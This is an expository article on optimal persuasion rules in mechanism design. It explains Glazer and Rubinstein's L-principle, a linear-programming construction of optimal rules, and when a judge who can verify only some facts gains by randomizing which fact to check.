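# Optimal decision rules for judges who can check only part of the evidence

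## The problem of a judge who cannot check everything

In economics, the theory of persuasion rules studies how a judge should decide whether to grant a request when the judge can verify only some of the facts. The person making the request knows the facts and wants a yes whatever they are, while the judge wants to grant the request only when the facts warrant it. The judge could be an insurer assessing a claim or a court with time for one more witness. The aim is to find the decision procedure that produces the fewest wrong answers, assuming that the person making the request knows the procedure and will exploit it. The theory belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction.

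Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, introduce the subject with a hiring decision. A candidate has held two similar jobs, and an employer wants to hire her only if she did well in both. She knows how she did but he does not, and he has time to talk thoroughly with only one of her former employers before he decides. Suppose that each job went either well or badly and that the four combinations are equally likely. GG denotes two good jobs, GB a good first job and a bad second one, BG the reverse, and BB two bad jobs.

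If the employer hires any candidate who claims two good jobs, all four kinds will make the claim, and he will be wrong three times in four. If he instead ignores what the candidate says, rings her first former employer and hires her on a good report, he will be wrong only about GB. That is one case in four, the same error rate as refusing everybody.

An employer who ignores the candidate also wastes what she knows. Suppose one good job is enough. If he rings the first former employer without listening to her, he still errs in one case out of four, because he turns BG away. If he asks her which former employer to ring, he makes no mistakes, because anyone with a good job will name it and BB has none to name. Her answer isn't proof, but he can use it to choose whom to ring. Under the stricter standard, a gain from listening is harder to find, and an inequality that Glazer and Rubinstein call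 the L-principle limits it.

### The parts of the problem

The employer is the *judge*, the uninformed party who makes the decision. Economists also call the judge the listener, principal or receiver. The candidate is the *speaker*, also called the agent or sender. Her *type* is everything she privately knows that is relevant to the right decision, so this example has four possible types. A *fact* is one part of her type that the judge can check separately, such as how her first job went.

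Which types the judge should accept depends on the problem. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer asks a judge to release a suspect because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. The request is justified if the witnesses' accounts differ, but one account alone gives no indication of whether they do.

The candidate's statement that she did well is *cheap talk*, because making it does not directly affect her payoff and any type can make it. *Hard evidence* is something a person can show only if the claim it supports is true. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, give the example of an archaeologist who may or may not have found a rare coin. He can produce the coin if and only if he has it. Producing it proves that he has it, but failing to produce it does not prove that he lacks it, because he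 may have left it at home.

Much of the economics of communication relies on differences in the types' preferences or in the costs of their actions, rather than on hard evidence. Here those differences are missing. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) points out that a job applicant wants the job regardless of her ability, and that in such settings nobody can communicate credibly without evidence.

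A *check* reveals the true value of a fact to the judge. A *rule* specifies what the speaker may say, what the judge will check after each thing she might say, and what he will decide given the result. A rule is *deterministic* if the speaker can predict exactly what the judge will check and decide, and *random* if chance determines some of this, as when the employer tosses a coin to choose whom to call.

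Judges want a low *mistake probability*, the chance of accepting an unjustified request or rejecting a justified one when the speaker plays to win. For each type x, let a(x) be the highest probability of acceptance that x can obtain by choosing her words well. The chance of a mistake about x, written μ(x), is then

- μ(x) = a(x) if the request is unjustified, and
- μ(x) = 1 − a(x) if it is justified.

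The mistake probability of the rule is the sum of p(x)μ(x) over all types, where p(x) is the probability of type x. Take the rule "claim two good jobs, and I will ring your first employer and hire you if he confirms it". GG is certain to get the job, so μ(GG) = 0. GB is also certain to get it, by lying about the second job, so μ(GB) = 1. The other two types are rightly refused whatever they say, because the first employer will not confirm their claim. The total is 1/4. This measure gives no weight to the candidate's interests and counts a wrong hire and a wrong refusal equally, though Glazer and Rubinstein note that their results still hold if some mistakes are worse for the judge than others.

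### Best replies, equilibrium and updating

A *best reply* is a plan that serves a person at least as well as any other, given what everyone else is doing. If the employer hires on the candidate's word, her best reply is to claim two good jobs whatever her type. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each party, in which every plan is a best reply to the rest. Hiring on her word cannot be part of an equilibrium, because once all four types make that claim, the employer does better by not believing it. In one equilibrium, the candidate says the same thing whatever her type, and the employer ignores it, calls the first former employer and acts on the report. Neither can gain by changing only their own plan. The game may also have other equilibria in which her words affect what the employer does.

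To find his best reply, the employer has to work out what a claim implies about the person making it. He can do this by *Bayesian updating*, which means multiplying the initial probability of each type by the chance that this type would make the claim, then dividing each product by the sum of the products. Suppose that GG, GB and BG all claim two good jobs, while BB, whom any call would expose, admits the truth. The probability of GG starts at 1/4 and rises to 1/3 (1/4 divided by 3/4) when the employer hears the claim. If he then calls the first former employer and hears a good report, he can rule out BG, and the probability rises to 1/2. If BB also made the claim, hearing it would leave the probability of GG at 1/4. So cheap talk can carry information, but how much depends on which types make the claim.

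The judge may also be tempted to abandon his rule once he has updated his beliefs. *Commitment* is his power to bind himself to a rule before the speaker acts. A judge with this power chooses a rule by foreseeing the speaker's best reply to it, then carries it out even if he would prefer something else given his updated beliefs. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that the power may come from outside the model, for instance from a wish to protect a reputation. Without commitment, a rule is workable only if it is the judge's strategy in an equilibrium.

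### Honest reports and what they can miss

Even with two facts and one call, the employer has an enormous number of possible rules, because he can allow any messages and use any scheme for choosing calls based on them. Economists usually shorten such a search with the *revelation principle*. According to this principle, any result that a rule produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a rule that asks people for their types and gives them no reason to lie. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the first version to Gibbard in 1973. It explains that the principle is useful because finding the best honest-reporting rule is a well-defined mathematical task, and the researcher can then translate the answer back into a more realistic procedure.

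The proof starts with any rule and the message each type of speaker sends under it in equilibrium. The judge can instead ask the speaker for her type and send that type's message on her behalf. If some type could gain by lying to him, she could also have gained under the original rule by copying another type's message, which is impossible in equilibrium.

Under the rule that relies on a call to the first former employer, GB lies and gets the job. The principle replaces this rule with an honest version, in which she admits that the second job went badly and the employer makes the same call and hires her anyway. She has no reason to lie, but he knowingly hires someone unfit. This is mathematically sound, but it is a strange picture of hiring and requires a good deal of commitment from the employer. Glazer and Rubinstein do not use the principle and instead allow arbitrary messages.

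Having several speakers adds another difficulty, because the principle makes honesty one equilibrium but does not exclude others. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that the principle holds across all environments only if the designer judges every rule by the equilibrium that is best for the designer. The proof uses two people who each want to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies, so joint lying is as stable as joint honesty. This problem does not arise with one speaker who only wants a yes, because all her best replies give her the same chance of acceptance and therefore give the judge the same mistake probability.

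A more serious gap arises when types differ in what they can prove. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied speakers whose true type limits the messages they can send. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, sets out their example, which can be recast as a hiring problem with a weak, a middling and a strong candidate. The weak candidate can pass as middling but not as strong, the middling one can pass as strong, and the strong one can pass only as herself. All three want the better of two posts, and the employer wants to give it only to the middling and strong candidates. He can do so by giving it to anyone who passes as strong, in which case the middling candidate gets it by misreporting. He cannot do so with a rule that relies on honest reports, because he would have to give the better post to a candidate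 who reports "middling", and the weak candidate would then report "middling" too.

The delegation argument fails because a lie that was useless under the old rule becomes useful under the new one. As *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) explains, it matters both whom a type can mimic and whom those types can mimic in turn. Green and Laffont's remedy was to restrict the messages with the *nested range condition*, which requires that if type t can report t′, then t can also make every report that t′ can make. The weak candidate violates it because she can report "middling" but not "strong", which the middling candidate can report. In Green and Laffont's setting, honest rules suffice for every purpose if and only if the condition holds. Singh and Wittman's *Implementation with partial verification* (2001) examined the condition's economic meaning and suggested that it may be too restrictive.

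Bull and Watson extended the condition to hard evidence. They call evidence *normal* when each type can present something that proves as much as all the evidence available to her combined. This is always true of a person who may hand over all her documents at once. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. Whichever she plays, the audience can't tell whether she can also play the other. A GG candidate who may show only one reference is in the same position, so the shortage of time that creates the judge's problem also makes the condition fail.

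The solution is to treat claims and evidence separately. In Strausz's approach, the rule assigns a speaker both a decision and the evidence she must show. A candidate can then freely say that she is middling, but the rule requires her to pass as strong before she gets the post. A weak candidate can make the same claim but cannot meet the requirement. In *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that Myerson's general revelation principle of 1982 applies directly if presenting evidence counts as an action rather than a form of communication.

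What a speaker must prove can still depend on more than her own type. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) gives an example with three types. Each can pass as herself, and type 1 can also pass as type 2, type 2 as type 3, and type 3 as type 1. The judge has to test whether the speaker can pass as type 2 if he wants to accept only types 1 and 2, but whether she can pass as type 3 if he wants to accept only types 2 and 3. Type 2 therefore faces a different test depending on which other type the judge wants to accept.

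### Four questions that separate the models

Either the judge or the speaker may pick the item examined. The employer with a telephone decides whom to ring, but another employer may have only a single reference letter that the candidate selected. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a difference in property rights over evidence. Sometimes physical limits determine those rights, since nobody can search every place where the archaeologist might have put the coin. A judge who picks the item can also keep the choice secret until the speaker has committed to a story. This matters because a job candidate who can predict the follow-up questions may lie about everything else, as Sher (2014) observes in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*. Control can also be shared, as in Ball and Kattwinkel's model, where the judge chooses the test but the speaker can fail it on purpose.

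The best rule depends on whether the judge's checks are limited in number or cost money. An employer with time for one call loses nothing by making it, so he only has to decide which call to make. If every call costs money, he must also decide whether preventing a possible mistake is worth the expense, and the best rule is not necessarily the one with the fewest mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein draw this contrast with a 1979 model by Townsend, in which an insurer decides whether to pay to verify a client's wealth. The judge in their own model only has to decide which evidence to check.

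In the two-jobs case, a candidate caught lying loses only her request. An unqualified candidate would expect a refusal if she told the truth, so she has nothing to lose by lying. If liars faced a penalty such as a fine, lying could leave her worse off than telling the truth.

The judge's problem depends on whether there is one speaker or several. Several speakers may know the same facts and want opposite rulings, like two lawyers arguing over the size of the damages, and then each has a motive to expose the other's false claims. Or each speaker may know only her own merits and compete with the others for a single prize. Ben-Porath and colleagues imagine a dean with one post to give and several departments asking for it. Here, a mistake means giving the post to the wrong department, and checking one department's claim also affects the chances of all the others.

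## The fewest mistakes possible when one of two facts can be checked

The employer with time for one phone call faces the simplest version of the judge's problem. There is one speaker, her type consists of two facts, and the judge chooses which fact to check. He can make only one check, which is free and always accurate. If he catches the speaker lying, he can refuse her request but cannot punish her further. Glazer and Rubinstein solved this version in 2004. They found a lower limit on the judge's mistakes that holds under every rule, and a way to construct a rule with the fewest mistakes possible.

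### What the judge can do

A type is a pair (i, j), where i is the value of fact 1 and j is the value of fact 2. The types that deserve acceptance make up the set A, and the rest, which deserve refusal, make up the set R. The judge knows which types are in A and how probable each type is, but not which type he is facing.

A rule gives the judge a plan for each message the speaker might send. The plan may involve chance, and it has up to three branches:

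- with probability π₀ he checks nothing and gives an answer that he fixed in advance;
- with probability π₁ he checks fact 1, and his answer depends on the value he finds;
- with probability π₂ he checks fact 2, and his answer depends on the value he finds.

The three probabilities add up to 1. The speaker knows which plan follows each message, but she cannot predict the random outcome. The judge could ask for a full account of both facts, the name of one former employer, or nothing.

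An undeserving speaker loses nothing by sending the same message as a deserving one. The judge can detect a lie only by checking a fact, and a speaker who lies about one fact will not be caught if the judge checks the other.

### The L-principle

Picture the types on a grid, with fact 1 running across and fact 2 running up. Take a deserving type (i, j). Then take an undeserving type (i, s), which has the same first fact, and an undeserving type (t, j), which has the same second fact. Glazer and Rubinstein call any such trio an *L*, with the deserving type at the corner. According to the L-principle, every rule satisfies

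μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1,

where μ is the chance of a mistake about each type.

To prove it, take any rule and let m be the message that gives (i, j) her best chance of acceptance. When she sends m, one of four things happens:

- the judge refuses her, with probability r;
- he accepts her without checking anything, with probability a₀;
- he checks fact 1, finds i and accepts her, with probability a₁;
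- he checks fact 2, finds j and accepts her, with probability a₂.

These probabilities add up to 1. Since (i, j) deserves acceptance, the chance of a mistake about her is μ(i, j) = r.

Now suppose that (i, s) sends m as well. If the judge makes no check, or checks fact 1, he sees exactly what he would have seen with (i, j), so he accepts her with probability at least a₀ + a₁. Her best message must do at least as well as m, and accepting her is a mistake, so μ(i, s) ≥ a₀ + a₁. By the same reasoning, (t, j) survives whenever the judge makes no check or checks fact 2, so μ(t, j) ≥ a₀ + a₂. Adding the three gives

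μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ r + 2a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 1 + a₀ ≥ 1.

Any way of accepting the deserving type also accepts at least one of the two imitators. Accepting without a check accepts both, so a₀ appears a second time in the sum. The proof holds for any number of types with any probabilities, and for random as well as deterministic rules.

In the two-jobs example, when the employer wants two good jobs, GG, GB and BG form an L. Each has probability 1/4, so by the principle his mistake probability is at least 1/4. He can achieve that by refusing everyone, so listening to the candidate cannot help him. When one good job is enough, BB is the only undeserving type. An L needs two undeserving types, so the principle sets no minimum on mistakes, and the employer can eliminate them by asking the candidate whom to ring.

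### Two facts that must add up to 1

Listening does help in another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples. Each fact is a number between 0 and 1, all pairs are equally likely, and the speaker deserves acceptance if her two numbers add up to at least 1. The types fill a unit square, and the probability of any group of types is its area. The types that deserve acceptance cover half of the square.

A judge who ignores the speaker does best by checking one fact, say the first, and accepting if it is at least 1/2. He then wrongly accepts types such as (0.6, 0.2) and wrongly refuses types such as (0.4, 0.9). Each group forms a triangle of area 1/8, so he makes a mistake with probability 1/4.

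Suppose instead that he asks the speaker to name a fact that is at least z, checks that fact, and accepts her if it reaches the bar. For a bar between 1/2 and 1, he makes mistakes about three triangles of types. One contains deserving speakers with two middling facts, neither of which reaches z. Its two short sides have length 2z − 1, so its area is (2z − 1)²/2. The other two contain undeserving speakers with one high fact and one very low one, and each has area (1 − z)²/2. The mistake probability is therefore

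(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)².

This is smallest at z = 2/3, where it equals 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. Setting different bars for the two facts does not improve on this.

Intuitively, the bar is 2/3 because a judge who accepts a speaker at that point has even odds of being right. If her first fact is exactly 2/3 and her second is lower, she deserves acceptance when the second is at least 1/3, and it is equally likely to lie above or below 1/3. Speakers just above the bar are more likely than not to deserve acceptance, and those just below it are more likely not to.

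Glazer and Rubinstein show that no rule, even a more elaborate or random one, does better than 1/6. They do this by filling part of the square with non-overlapping L's. They cut the square into nine smaller squares with sides of length 1/3, then cut each in two along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. This gives 18 triangles, each with area 1/18. In the table, "upper" means the half of a small square nearer to the point (1, 1), and "lower" means the other half.

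| Deserving types (x, y) | Imitators with the same fact 1 | Imitators with the same fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre square, upper half | (x, y − 1/3): bottom middle, upper half | (x − 1/3, y): middle left, upper half |
| Middle right square, lower half | (x, y − 1/3): bottom right, lower half | (x − 2/3, y): middle left, lower half |
| Top middle square, lower half | (x, y − 2/3): bottom middle, lower half | (x − 1/3, y): top left, lower half |

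The type (0.6, 0.5) lies in the upper half of the centre square. Moving down by 1/3 gives about (0.6, 0.17), and moving left by 1/3 gives about (0.27, 0.5). Both of these new types have sums below 1, so the three types form an L. The same shifts work for every other type in that triangle, and together these L's exactly fill the three triangles in the first row. The mistake chances in each L sum to at least 1, so the three triangles contribute at least the area of one triangle, 1/18, to the mistake probability. The other two rows each contribute at least as much. The nine triangles in the table do not overlap, so the total is at least 3/18, or 1/6, under any rule. The simple rule that demands one fact of at least 2/3 is therefore optimal.

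### Counting mistakes on a grid

With finitely many equally likely types, the same method only requires counting. If a rule makes H mistakes and the grid contains H L's, no two of which share a type, then no rule can make fewer mistakes.

Suppose that each fact is a whole number from 1 to 5 and that the speaker deserves acceptance if the sum is at least 7. Ten of the 25 types qualify. A judge who ignores what she says does best by checking one fact and accepting a 4 or a 5, which gets six types wrong. He can do better by asking her to show him a 5. He then wrongly refuses (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), who have no 5 to show, and wrongly accepts (1, 5) and (5, 1), making five mistakes, or a mistake probability of 1/5. If he also accepted anyone who could show a 4, he would accept the three deserving types but also four more undeserving ones, making six mistakes.

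Five separate L's confirm that five mistakes is the minimum:

| Deserving type | Same fact 1 | Same fact 2 | Mistake when the judge asks for a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (1, 5) | accepts (1, 5) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) | refuses (3, 4) |
| (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | refuses (4, 3) |
| (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | accepts (5, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | refuses (4, 4) |

The judge makes exactly one mistake in each L and none outside them. Under any other rule, the errors in each row must also add up to at least one mistake, though the rule could spread them differently, for example by giving each of two imitators an even chance of acceptance.

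### Finding the best rule by linear programming

Separate L's can prove that a rule is optimal, but somebody has to think of the rule first. For problems with a finite number of types, Glazer and Rubinstein found a systematic way to construct one. It begins by assigning an unknown number κ(x) to each type x and choosing these numbers to

minimise the sum of p(x)κ(x) over all types,

subject to

- κ(i, j) + κ(i, s) + κ(t, j) ≥ 1 for every L, and
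- κ(x) ≥ 0 for every type x.

This is a *linear program*, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software can solve even large linear programs. The 5-by-5 example has 25 unknowns and 35 L's, whereas there are infinitely many possible rules.

By the L-principle, the mistake chances under any rule satisfy the constraints. The minimum of the program is therefore a lower limit on the mistake probability. To show that the judge can reach this limit, Glazer and Rubinstein turn the solution into a rule:

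1. The judge asks the speaker for her type and refuses her if she claims an undeserving one.
2. If she claims a deserving type (i, j), he finds b₁, the smallest κ among undeserving types whose first fact is i. He also finds b₂, the smallest κ among undeserving types whose second fact is j. If there are no such types, he uses 1.
3. If κ(i, j) is above zero, he refuses her outright with probability κ(i, j), checks fact 1 with probability b₁ and checks fact 2 with probability b₂.
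4. If κ(i, j) is zero, he never refuses her outright. He checks fact 1 with some probability no greater than b₁ and fact 2 with some probability no greater than b₂, choosing the two so that they add up to 1.
5. After a check, he accepts her if and only if the fact is as she claimed.

The probabilities in step 3 add up to 1, as required. If κ(i, j) is above zero, at least one L with (i, j) at its corner must sum to exactly 1. Otherwise we could lower κ(i, j) without breaking any constraint, and the original numbers would not have been a solution. The imitators in that L must be the ones with the smallest κ, because replacing either with a smaller one would take the sum below 1. In step 4, suitable probabilities exist because the constraints ensure that b₁ and b₂ add up to at least 1.

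Under this rule, an undeserving type (i, j) can win only by claiming a deserving type that shares one of her facts, and only if the judge checks the shared fact. If the shared fact is fact 1, he checks it with probability at most the smallest κ among undeserving types whose first fact is i. She is one of those types, so her chance of acceptance is at most κ(i, j). The same holds for fact 2. A deserving type who tells the truth wins with probability 1 − κ(i, j), and she would lie only if that improved her chances. So the chance of a mistake about each type is at most its κ. The total cannot fall below the program's minimum, so the rule is optimal.

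In the 5-by-5 example, one solution sets κ to 1 for the five types the judge gets wrong and to 0 for all others. Suppose the speaker claims to be (5, 2). The only undeserving type whose first fact is 5 is (5, 1), which has κ = 1, so b₁ = 1. The undeserving types whose second fact is 2 all have κ = 0, so b₂ = 0. The judge therefore checks fact 1 for certain. If she claims to be (3, 4), which has κ = 1, he refuses her outright. If she claims to be (5, 5), he may check either fact. This is the same rule as asking the speaker to show a 5.

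The program leaves out some of the limits on what a rule can do. If (i, j), (i, s) and (t, j) all deserve acceptance, they do not form an L, so the constraints allow κ(i, j) = 0 alongside κ(i, s) = κ(t, j) = 1. No rule could produce those values, because at least one of the two refused types could improve her chances by copying (i, j). Leaving out these limits does no harm, because such combinations involve mistakes that no constraint requires and so never appear in a solution to the program.

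Every linear program has a companion program called its *dual*, which here explains why counting L's works. Suppose each L has a weight of zero or more, and the weights of all the L's containing a type x add up to at most p(x). The sum of the weights is then a lower limit on the mistake probability, because each L contributes at least its own weight. By a standard theorem, the largest possible sum equals the program's minimum. In the 5-by-5 grid, a weight of 1/25 on each L in the table gives a sum of 5/25. In other problems the best weights fall on L's that overlap, so counting separate ones is not enough. Glazer and Rubinstein also use the weights to show that the optimal rule is credible, meaning that the judge would be willing to follow it even without commitment.

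This linear program always has a solution at a corner of the region that its constraints allow. Alon proved in *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics- II* that at every corner each κ is 0, 1/2 or 1. The judge therefore needs at most a fair coin to randomize his decisions, and in some problems he does need one. Glazer and Rubinstein had conjectured that the value 1/2 would occur only for undeserving types, but Alon found a counterexample with four possible values for each fact.

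### Why the best rule errs at most one time in three

Two crude rules limit how badly the judge can do. Let δ be the probability that the speaker deserves acceptance. If the judge refuses everyone, he makes a mistake with probability δ.

Under the other rule, the judge asks the speaker for both facts and rejects her if the facts she claims would not make her deserving. Otherwise, the judge tosses a fair coin to decide which fact to check and accepts her if that fact is as she claimed. A deserving speaker tells the truth and is always accepted. An undeserving speaker must lie about at least one fact to have a chance, so the judge catches her at least half the time. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most (1 − δ)/2.

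If δ is at most 1/3, refusing everyone keeps the mistake probability at or below 1/3. If δ is greater than 1/3, the coin rule keeps it below 1/3, because (1 − δ)/2 is then less than 1/3. An optimal rule is at least as good as both, so its mistake probability never exceeds 1/3, whatever the facts, the standard for acceptance and the probabilities of the types.

No smaller limit would hold in general. Suppose that each fact has three equally likely values, independent of each other, and that the speaker deserves acceptance only if her two facts are the same. Three of the nine types qualify. Each can serve as the corner of a separate L:

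- (1, 1), with (1, 2) and (2, 1);
- (2, 2), with (2, 3) and (3, 2);
- (3, 3), with (3, 1) and (1, 3).

These L's divide all nine types among them, so every rule makes at least three mistakes. The judge can do no better than to refuse everyone. Knowing one fact gives him no information about whether the other matches it, and a matching speaker's imitators can send any message that would get her accepted.

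Checking one of two facts lowers the judge's worst-case mistake probability from 1/2 to 1/3. Without a check, every type would send whichever message offered the best chance of acceptance, so he would have to treat them all alike. This guarantee weakens as the number of facts grows. If he can still check only one of n facts, a speaker who lies about one fact escapes a random check with probability (n − 1)/n. The better of the same two crude rules then has a mistake probability of at most (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 2/5 for three facts and approaches 1/2 as n increases.

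### Unequal errors, the speaker's interests and honest speakers

Glazer and Rubinstein's results also hold when some errors are worse for the judge than others. If c(x) measures how bad an error about type x is, the linear program uses p(x)c(x) in place of p(x). The L-principle is unaffected because it concerns only the chance of each mistake.

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the two-jobs example with the stricter standard, refusing everyone and calling the first employer are equally good when all errors are equally bad. The employer should refuse everyone if hiring an unfit candidate is worse than turning away a fit one, and make the call if it is less bad. In the example with two numbers that must add up to 1, the best rule that requires one fact above a common bar sets that bar at 2/3 when all errors are equally bad, and at 3/4 when a wrong acceptance is twice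 as bad as a wrong refusal.

Giving no weight to the speaker's interests has larger consequences. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with another 5-by-5 grid of equally likely types, in which the speaker deserves acceptance if her two facts add up to 6, 8 or 10. Nine types qualify, and the fewest mistakes possible is eight. Two very different rules achieve it:

| | Show me a 5 | Check either fact on a coin toss |
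|---|---|---|
| Deserving types accepted | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Undeserving types accepted | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16, each half the time |
| Expected mistakes | 8 | 8 |
| Overall chance of acceptance | 9/25 | 17/25 |

The judge has no reason to prefer either rule, but the speaker is almost twice as likely to be accepted under the coin toss. All the mistakes under the coin toss are wrong acceptances, while asking for a 5 leads to some wrong acceptances and also always rejects four deserving types. An institution that cared even slightly about applicants would choose the coin toss, and one that was slightly more worried about wrong acceptances would ask for the 5.

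The theory also assumes that speakers lie whenever it helps them. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested behaviour in a laboratory experiment at the University of Nottingham with 540 participants, divided among several versions of the game. In the version closest to this model, the speaker saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and made a claim about each. She deserved acceptance if the cards added up to at least 11. The judge then looked at one card of his choice and accepted or refused. He earned a point for a correct decision, and she earned a point if he accepted. Each participant played 30 rounds.

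This grid contains 15 separate L's among its 81 types, so a judge facing speakers who play to win can be right at most 66 times in 81, or about 81% of the time. He can do this by checking the card with the higher claimed value and accepting if that card is at least 7. The real speakers were somewhat more honest than the theory assumes. Those with undeserving hands reported them truthfully about 19% of the time, even though this almost always led to a refusal.

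Burdea and colleagues calculated how various rules would have performed against the messages that speakers actually sent. Checking the higher claim and accepting a 7 or more would have been right 81.7% of the time. Also requiring that the claimed values add up to at least 11 and that the checked card match the claim raises this to 84.8%. These extra conditions make no difference against speakers who play to win, because anyone with a 7 or higher can meet them, but they let the judge benefit from real speakers' honest admissions and clumsy lies. The best response the researchers identified would have been right 85.3% of the time, so the stricter version of the theoretical rule achieved more than 99% of that success rate.

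The judges in the experiment did less well, at 78%. They had not announced a rule in advance, and the speakers were responding to how the judges actually behaved. If a judge had publicly committed to the stricter rule, speakers might have learned to lie more skilfully, which could have removed some of the rule's advantage. The loss would be limited, because the rule never accepts a speaker without a 7 or higher. Even if every speaker played perfectly against it, the judge would accept everyone with such a card and refuse everyone else, which is the right decision in 66 of 81 cases.

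## When the judge should choose at random what to check

Under a deterministic rule, the speaker knows which fact the judge will check, so she can say whatever suits her about the other. The judge therefore learns nothing from her claim about the unchecked fact, and his rule amounts to two lists, one of acceptable values for fact 1 and one for fact 2. He accepts any speaker who has a value on either list, since she can point to it, and rejects everyone else. "Show me a 5" is a rule of this kind.

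If the speaker has to describe both facts before the judge tosses a coin to decide which one to check, a lie about either could get her request rejected. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, describe chance in their earlier model as a "verification device" because it lets the judge get more information from the speaker than he verifies. But a speaker who lies about only one fact goes undetected half the time. Whether the judge should use the coin depends on which types of speaker deserve acceptance.

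### Two testimonies that may conflict

Tossing a coin works well in the case of the lawyer who says that two witnesses contradict each other. Suppose that each witness gave one of I possible accounts, that all pairs of accounts are equally likely, and that the judge should release the suspect only if the two accounts differ. There are I² types, and the I types in which both witnesses gave the same account are undeserving. If the judge releases everyone, he makes I mistakes.

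Now suppose the judge uses the coin rule described earlier. He asks the lawyer what each witness said, then tosses a fair coin to decide which witness to question. He makes no mistakes when the accounts differ. He wrongly releases each of the I undeserving types with probability 1/2, so he makes I/2 mistakes on average.

The L-principle shows that no rule does better. With two possible accounts, a single L requires one mistake, which is I/2. With three or more, we can arrange the accounts in a circle and take the deserving types (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on to (I, 1). Each is the corner of an L whose other members are two matching pairs. For instance, (1, 1) and (2, 2) can both imitate (1, 2). Adding the inequalities for these I Ls counts every matching pair twice, so the deserving types' chances of a mistake plus twice those of the matching pairs total at least I. The total number of mistakes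 is therefore at least I/2.

A deterministic rule makes at least I − 1 mistakes. Under such a rule, the judge is either certainly right or certainly wrong about each type. If he is wrong about every matching pair, he makes I mistakes. If he is right about one, say (1, 1), then for every other account j he must be wrong about (1, j) or (j, j), because these two types form an L with (1, 1). This gives a separate mistake for each of the other I − 1 accounts. He makes exactly I − 1 mistakes if he asks the lawyer to point to a witness who gave any account except number 1, which is impossible only for (1, 1).

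With ten possible accounts, releasing everyone is wrong in 10% of cases, the best deterministic rule in 9%, and the coin in 5%.

Choosing at random what to check does not help when the speaker has to show that two facts are the same. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that refusing everyone is the best rule not only with three values, as in the earlier example, but with any larger number I, and that it makes I mistakes. Flipping a coin to choose which fact to check would let each of the I² − I undeserving types through half the time, because each can truthfully report one fact and pretend that the other matches it. With ten values, that makes 45 mistakes instead of 10.

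### Two true facts out of three

When the speaker has to show that the sum of two numbers is large enough, as in the earlier 5-by-5 grid, a deterministic rule can be optimal. With three facts, there may be no optimal rule that is deterministic. Suppose each of three facts is true or false, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The speaker deserves acceptance if at least two facts are true, but the judge can still check only one.

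The judge can ask the speaker to name two true facts, toss a coin to choose which one to check, and accept her if it is true. Deserving speakers, who have at least two true facts, always pass. A speaker with one true fact names it along with a false one and passes half the time, and a speaker with none always fails. Three of the eight equally likely types have exactly one true fact, so the judge makes an average of 1.5 mistakes across the eight types, a mistake probability of 3/16.

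The L-principle shows that this is the minimum. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the type (1, 1, 0) forms an L with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which each differ from it in one fact, so the chances of a mistake on these three types add up to at least 1. The same holds for (1, 0, 1) with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and for (0, 1, 1) with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Adding the three inequalities counts each type with two true facts once and each type with one true fact twice, so twice the total is at least 3, and the total is at least 1.5.

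A deterministic rule makes a whole number of mistakes, so it must make at least two. The judge can make exactly two by accepting anyone who can show that fact 1 or fact 2 is true. The judge is then wrong only about the speakers whose single true fact is one of those two.

### Why a fair coin is enough for two facts

When there are only two facts, the judge never needs more than a fair coin. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an optimal rule as assigning a coin to each claim that, if true, would make the speaker deserving. Each side of the coin carries one of three instructions: refuse, check fact 1, or check fact 2. If both sides carry the same instruction, the toss makes no difference.

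Alon's theorem, that the linear program has a solution in which every variable is 0, 1/2 or 1, depends on a lemma about systems of equations. Suppose a system has as many equations as unknowns and exactly one solution, and each equation has at most two unknowns, with coefficients of 1 or −1, and a whole number on the right. Then every unknown is a whole number or half a whole number.

The testimonies show where the halves come from. With three possible accounts, let a, b and c be the mistake chances for the three matching pairs. The optimal rule makes no mistakes about deserving types, and the three L's give

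a + b = 1, b + c = 1, c + a = 1.

Adding the outer two equations and subtracting the middle one gives 2a = 1.

To prove the lemma in general, Alon draws a point for each unknown and a line for each equation, joining the unknowns it contains. An equation with one unknown becomes a loop at a single point. Because the solution is unique, every connected part has as many lines as points, and so contains exactly one closed circuit. Following the equations around that circuit gives a whole number for either an unknown or twice an unknown. The other unknowns in that part follow by addition and subtraction. Each part therefore requires dividing by 2 at most once, so every unknown is a whole number or half of one.

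An L contains three unknowns, so Alon first removes one. If the number for the deserving type is 0 or 1, he substitutes that value. If it is a fraction, he sets aside one equation containing it and uses that equation to calculate it at the end. He can then replace any other equations containing it with statements that certain undeserving types have equal numbers, each of which involves only two unknowns.

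### When the judge needs no coin

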